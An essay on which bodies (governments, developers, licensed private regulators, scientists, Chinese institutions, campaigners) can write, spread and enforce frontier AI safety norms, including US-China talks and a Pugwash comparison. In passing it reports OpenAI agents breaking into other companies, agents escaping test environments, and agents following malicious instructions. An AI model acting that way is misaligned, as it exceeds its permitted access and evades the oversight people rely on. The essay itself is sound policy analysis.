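Frontier AI safety norms need more than one kind of carrier. Developers and evaluators know enough to write detailed norms, but only governments can make every developer follow them and punish those that don't. Scientists have sometimes helped prepare agreements between rival powers, but only when officials wanted their advice. China is the hardest case, because foreign campaigners and auditors have little influence there and official talks with the United States have produced few details.

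Spreading a norm involves four tasks. Suppose the norm is that a developer must quickly report any AI agent that breaks into someone else's computers. Someone has to write the norm, which includes deciding what counts as a break-in and whether "quickly" means an hour or a month. Someone has to persuade developers or lawmakers to adopt it. Someone then has to check whether companies report what they should, and someone has to respond when a company doesn't.

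| Carrier | Writing the norm | Winning adoption | Checking compliance | Answering breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Slow, and short of technical staff | Can pass laws and bargain with other governments | Can demand access | Fines, bans, export controls |
| Developers | Know the technology best | Can adopt a norm at once, but rivals may not follow | Can check themselves, which outsiders have to take on trust | Can discipline their own staff, but not a rival |
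| Licensed private regulators | Write detailed rules to meet a government's targets | Rely on a law that makes companies hire them | Their main job | Can withhold approval |
| Scientists | Can agree on definitions across borders | Can persuade officials in private | Can invent methods | None |
| Civil society | Can demand what companies would leave out | Publicity and lobbying | Trackers, and evidence from insiders | Publicity and lawsuits |

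### An international agency

The best argument for giving the job to governments is that a model trained in one country can harm people everywhere, and no private body can inspect a data centre against its owner's will. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would certify that each country regulates its frontier developers properly. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country without that certificate could not import the most advanced AI chips. OpenAI's leaders also suggested a similar agency in 2023.

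Losing access to chips would be a real penalty, something most human rights treaties lack. Belfield thinks the plan could work because so few companies make the equipment. The sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Inspectors might not have to read a company's code. In one proposal he describes, an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run.

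The plan assumes that dangerous models will keep needing enormous computing power. Several governments have used 10²⁶ calculations in training as a threshold for closer scrutiny. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched in three years with about 4 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. Belfield acknowledges that such improvements would weaken his case.

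Chips may also be losing their value as leverage over China. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own. He also thinks China is probably many years behind, so the leverage could last for a while. But it would work only if Chinese officials believed that Washington would lift its restrictions in return for inspections, and Washington currently uses those restrictions to stay ahead of China.

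Supporters of an agreement can reply that it doesn't need to start with inspectors. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group's members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" that November. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the prime minister proposed four safeguards: humans stay in control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and the public benefits. Britain's AI Security Institute is to draft technical standards.

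The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute told the prime minister there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Diplomats can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented, but they could agree to hold back a model until someone invents one.

Britain is also promoting a norm that it has not yet made law at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. The agreement will need the approval of the United States, China and the technology industry, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. One senior figure familiar with the discussions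 suggested something like a "coalition of the willing". A coalition without the United States and China would exclude the governments with authority over nearly all the leading developers.

### Norms written by developers

Developers see problems first and can change their own practices without waiting for a parliament. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it. He also explains how he thinks good practices spread, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says once a few have done this, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

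thezvi likes this but sees two problems. Candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. And Anthropic has to stay near the front of the AI race to set an example, which pushes its rivals to go faster too.

Anthropic's latest measures show how far a company will go alone. It postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

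In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. A company in the lead could gain from rules that slow everyone down, even if its chief executive sincerely believes in them.

Amodei in effect replies that others should do the checking and punishing. His proposed law would have government agencies or licensed private bodies test models, and would let the authorities block training or deployment. States could pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and a company that obeyed all the rules could still be sued for harm. This is far from self-regulation, but developers would still have a great deal of influence over the technical thresholds, which can be set so high that no model ever crosses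 them.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more elaborate division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments are too slow and know too little to write detailed rules for AI, while companies can't be trusted to write their own. In their plan, a government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete on quality and price.

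Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, much as plants in Gujarat chose lenient auditors. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government check each regulator's results and withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the target. That could work well for common harms such as fraud, because the government would soon notice if one regulator's clients produced twice as many cases as another's.

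Judging licensed regulators by outcomes works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the government will accept a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe among a regulator's clients. A regulator that meets this target has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰). A regulator whose clients run a 5% risk each year still has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that a regulator had met the target.

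The government could instead count smaller incidents, such as agents that escape from test environments, and repeat some of the regulators' inspections itself. That would require many experts, and the plan was proposed because experts are scarce. California's new law on independent verification organisations is close to this model, so California may be the first to learn how many experts a government needs for this work.

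### What did scientists change in the Cold War?

Scientists from rival countries can sometimes agree on technical facts even when their governments agree on little. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. This was the first of the Pugwash conferences, which still take place. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examines what these and similar contacts achieved. According to Price's summary, Evangelista makes the very large claim that scientists working across borders prepared the ground for a peaceful end to the Cold War.

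The early results were mixed. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested using sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, so that fewer foreign inspections would be needed. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the idea of a few stations, but the two governments could not agree on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

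Efforts to limit missile defence went better. American scientists argued at these meetings that such defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Soviet prime minister Alexei Kosygin rejected that argument when American leaders made it to him in 1967, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Evangelista partly credits the scientists. Soviet leaders also had a more ordinary motive, since the United States had by then started to build its own defences and might have built better ones.

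The best evidence comes from the 1980s. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, but American officials doubted that anyone could verify a ban. In 1986, Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, helped the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American NGO, install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet government had resisted foreign monitoring on its territory for decades. The NGO showed that monitoring was possible, but the Reagan administration continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

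Scientists thus put much the same case to both governments, but only one accepted it. Evangelista explains such differences by how each country made decisions. In the Soviet Union, few people could reach the leader, but once persuaded, the leader could act quickly. In the United States, scientists could easily find a sympathetic senator, but they had to win over many more people before policy changed. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending, so the scientists may have mainly shown him how to do it.

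Emanuel Adler's study of arms control experts, *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), starts earlier, within the United States in the late 1950s. American strategists and scientists worked out the idea that two enemies could share an interest in avoiding accidental war and surprise attack while both kept their weapons. The idea became policy after John F. Kennedy took office and brought several of these experts into government. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had attended Pugwash meetings. Adler stresses that politicians selected the idea, and that it reached Soviet experts and officials later.

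These cases suggest that scientists are good at writing norms and working out how to check them, but depend on officials for everything else. Susan Burgerman, in another book that Price reviews, reaches a similar conclusion about peace agreements in civil wars. Campaigners needed leaders who controlled the armed forces and cared about their country's reputation. For AI, the equivalent would be leaders who can control their countries' AI developers and who want an agreement.

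### Who can reach developers in China?

The closest equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. The first took place in England in October 2023. Its conveners included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. At a second meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.

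The scientists wrote those norms before most governments had thought about them. But no one has the authority to decide when a system has violated them. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, the public relied on OpenAI, the victims and investigators invited by OpenAI to learn whether the incident was serious.

Yao may matter most for what happens in China. He teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and in 2024 President Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his work. In Acharya's account, trusted insiders like him can present a foreign norm as a local initiative. However, the letter was about teaching and doesn't show that Xi has accepted the red lines.

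Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, deals with developers more directly. In July 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing frontier risks. Like the American frameworks, this one names dangerous capabilities and sets warning levels for them. The laboratory then tested leading models and reported that none had crossed a red line. A Chinese company can adopt this framework without appearing to copy an American rival, although the laboratory can't force it to.

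In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, also signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open. The commitments did not require a company to say which capabilities would make it stop. The alliance works closely with a government research academy, so the promises were less independent of the state than the phrase "industry commitments" suggests. Published policies also show little sign of the commitments. In July 2026, the AI Safety Index still found no published framework from DeepSeek or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

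The Chinese government has much more power over these companies. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the Chinese public. The assessments have concentrated on forbidden political content and similar harms. The officials who run them would not need a foreign treaty to add tests for whether a model can help with bioweapons or escape human control.

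Outsiders can test some Chinese models without anyone's permission, because companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights. In September 2025, an American government institute reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. But such tests come after publication, when the company can no longer take the weights back. If Terman is right about criticism from rivals, Chinese officials will also find a report from Washington easier to dismiss than the same finding from Singapore or Shanghai.

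### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After a summit between Trump and Xi later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

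Even a modest aim like a warning channel requires new domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share with each other. California requires large developers to report incidents, but the reports go to a state office. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

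Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On the same trip, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might "control or stifle" AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account records that both leaders supported cooperation but describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

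Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. When Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing.

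The summit therefore produced some public endorsement, but no formal adoption or checking. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks the limited results in September may already have been close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees some use in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Pugwash also had modest results for years, though nuclear weapons changed more slowly than AI does.

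### Campaigners and the people affected

Civil society groups can speak for people who bear the risks of AI but have no part in the decisions, and can ask for things no developer would propose. When Amodei published his plan for legislation, some AI safety experts said the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

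Demands for a ban could help more moderate proposals even if they fail. Price cites Rebecca Johnson, who studied campaigns against nuclear weapons and argued that grassroots groups raise the pressure on politicians, who then turn to moderate experts for "reasonable" solutions. If the same happens with AI, campaigners for a ban may do more for a compulsory waiting period than for the ban itself. Price cautions that nobody knows how often this works.

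The main objection is that nobody elected these groups. An NGO may claim to speak for humanity while representing a few thousand supporters and a handful of donors. The usual reply is that an NGO can only try to persuade, and that people who disagree can found another one. This is a good defence of groups that only criticise, but it is weaker once a law or a company gives a private body power over others, for example as a licensed regulator.

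### Who chose them, and whom does the public trust?

Most private carriers of AI norms either took on the role themselves or were chosen by the companies they examine. OpenAI picked its own embedded assessors, and scientists joined the dialogues by invitation. Much of the money comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has funded many AI safety groups, including GovAI. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Donors like these decide which groups can afford staff, though they don't necessarily control what the groups say.

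Work on technical standards has similar problems. Google's charitable arm funded *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study of how governments and standard-setters could make their AI rules fit together. Two of the study's ten advisers worked for Microsoft, and all ten worked for organisations based in North America or Europe. The researchers disclose their funding and say they had no conflicts of interest. Even so, a company in Nairobi may have to follow the resulting standards although none of the advisers worked for an organisation based in its region.

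Governments have not done much better at including poorer countries. A United Nations advisory body reported in 2024 that seven rich countries belonged to all seven of the prominent AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 countries belonged to none. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to every member. These let poorer countries help describe the risks and discuss rules, but give them no power over the companies. The G20 includes India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, so poorer countries would have more of a voice in Britain's compact than in a deal between the United States and China.

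In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own country to do it, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. A norm seen as American or Chinese therefore starts at a disadvantage in much of the world. Trust in one's own country also varies widely. Most Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, while fewer than half of Americans did.

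Scientists do well in other surveys. A 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of about 48,000 people in 47 countries found more confidence in universities and healthcare institutions than in governments or companies to develop and use AI in the public interest. The question was about developing and using AI, not overseeing it. Neither survey asked about evaluators such as METR, and most people have probably never heard of them.

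American voters are clearer about wanting rules than about who should enforce them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. But Trump can veto any bill, and an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto of an AI safety law, they would need 11 other senators and up to 40 other representatives.
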